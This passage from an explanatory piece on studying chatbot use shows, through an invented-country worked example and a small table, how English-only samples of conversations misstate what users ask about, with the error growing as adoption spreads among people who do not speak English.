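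Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment to test whether better quality in a language increases use. Researchers could compare countries where the model improved a lot in the main language with similar countries where it hardly improved. If adoption then rose by 5 points in the first group and 4 in the second, better language support could account for about one point, and the other four would probably have occurred anyway.

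### What a study of English conversations can describe

In the invented country above, a study limited to English covers 71% of current users but only 20% of adults. It may therefore describe today's users fairly well, especially if English speakers use chatbots for much the same things as other users.

Suppose instead that 30% of English-speaking users ask about health, compared with 60% of the others. The English-only study finds 30%, while the true figure for all users is 39%. If adoption among people who do not know English then rises from 5% to 25%, they become the majority of users:

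| | Today | After wider adoption |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers as a share of users | 71% | 33% |
| Share of all users who ask about health | 39% | 50% |
| Result of an English-only study | 30% | 30% |

The study's error grows from 9 points to 20, although its method and the habits of English speakers stay the same. Researchers who repeated the study every year would report no change, even as people previously kept out by language started using chatbots.

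Restricting a study to English also leaves out some of what bilingual people use chatbots for. A student in Aruba who discusses economics in English and family recipes in Papiamentu would appear to use a chatbot only for economics. Khona's Indian respondents, whose prompts were all in English or a mixture of Hindi and English, may have relatives who ask ChatGPT different things in Marathi or Tamil.
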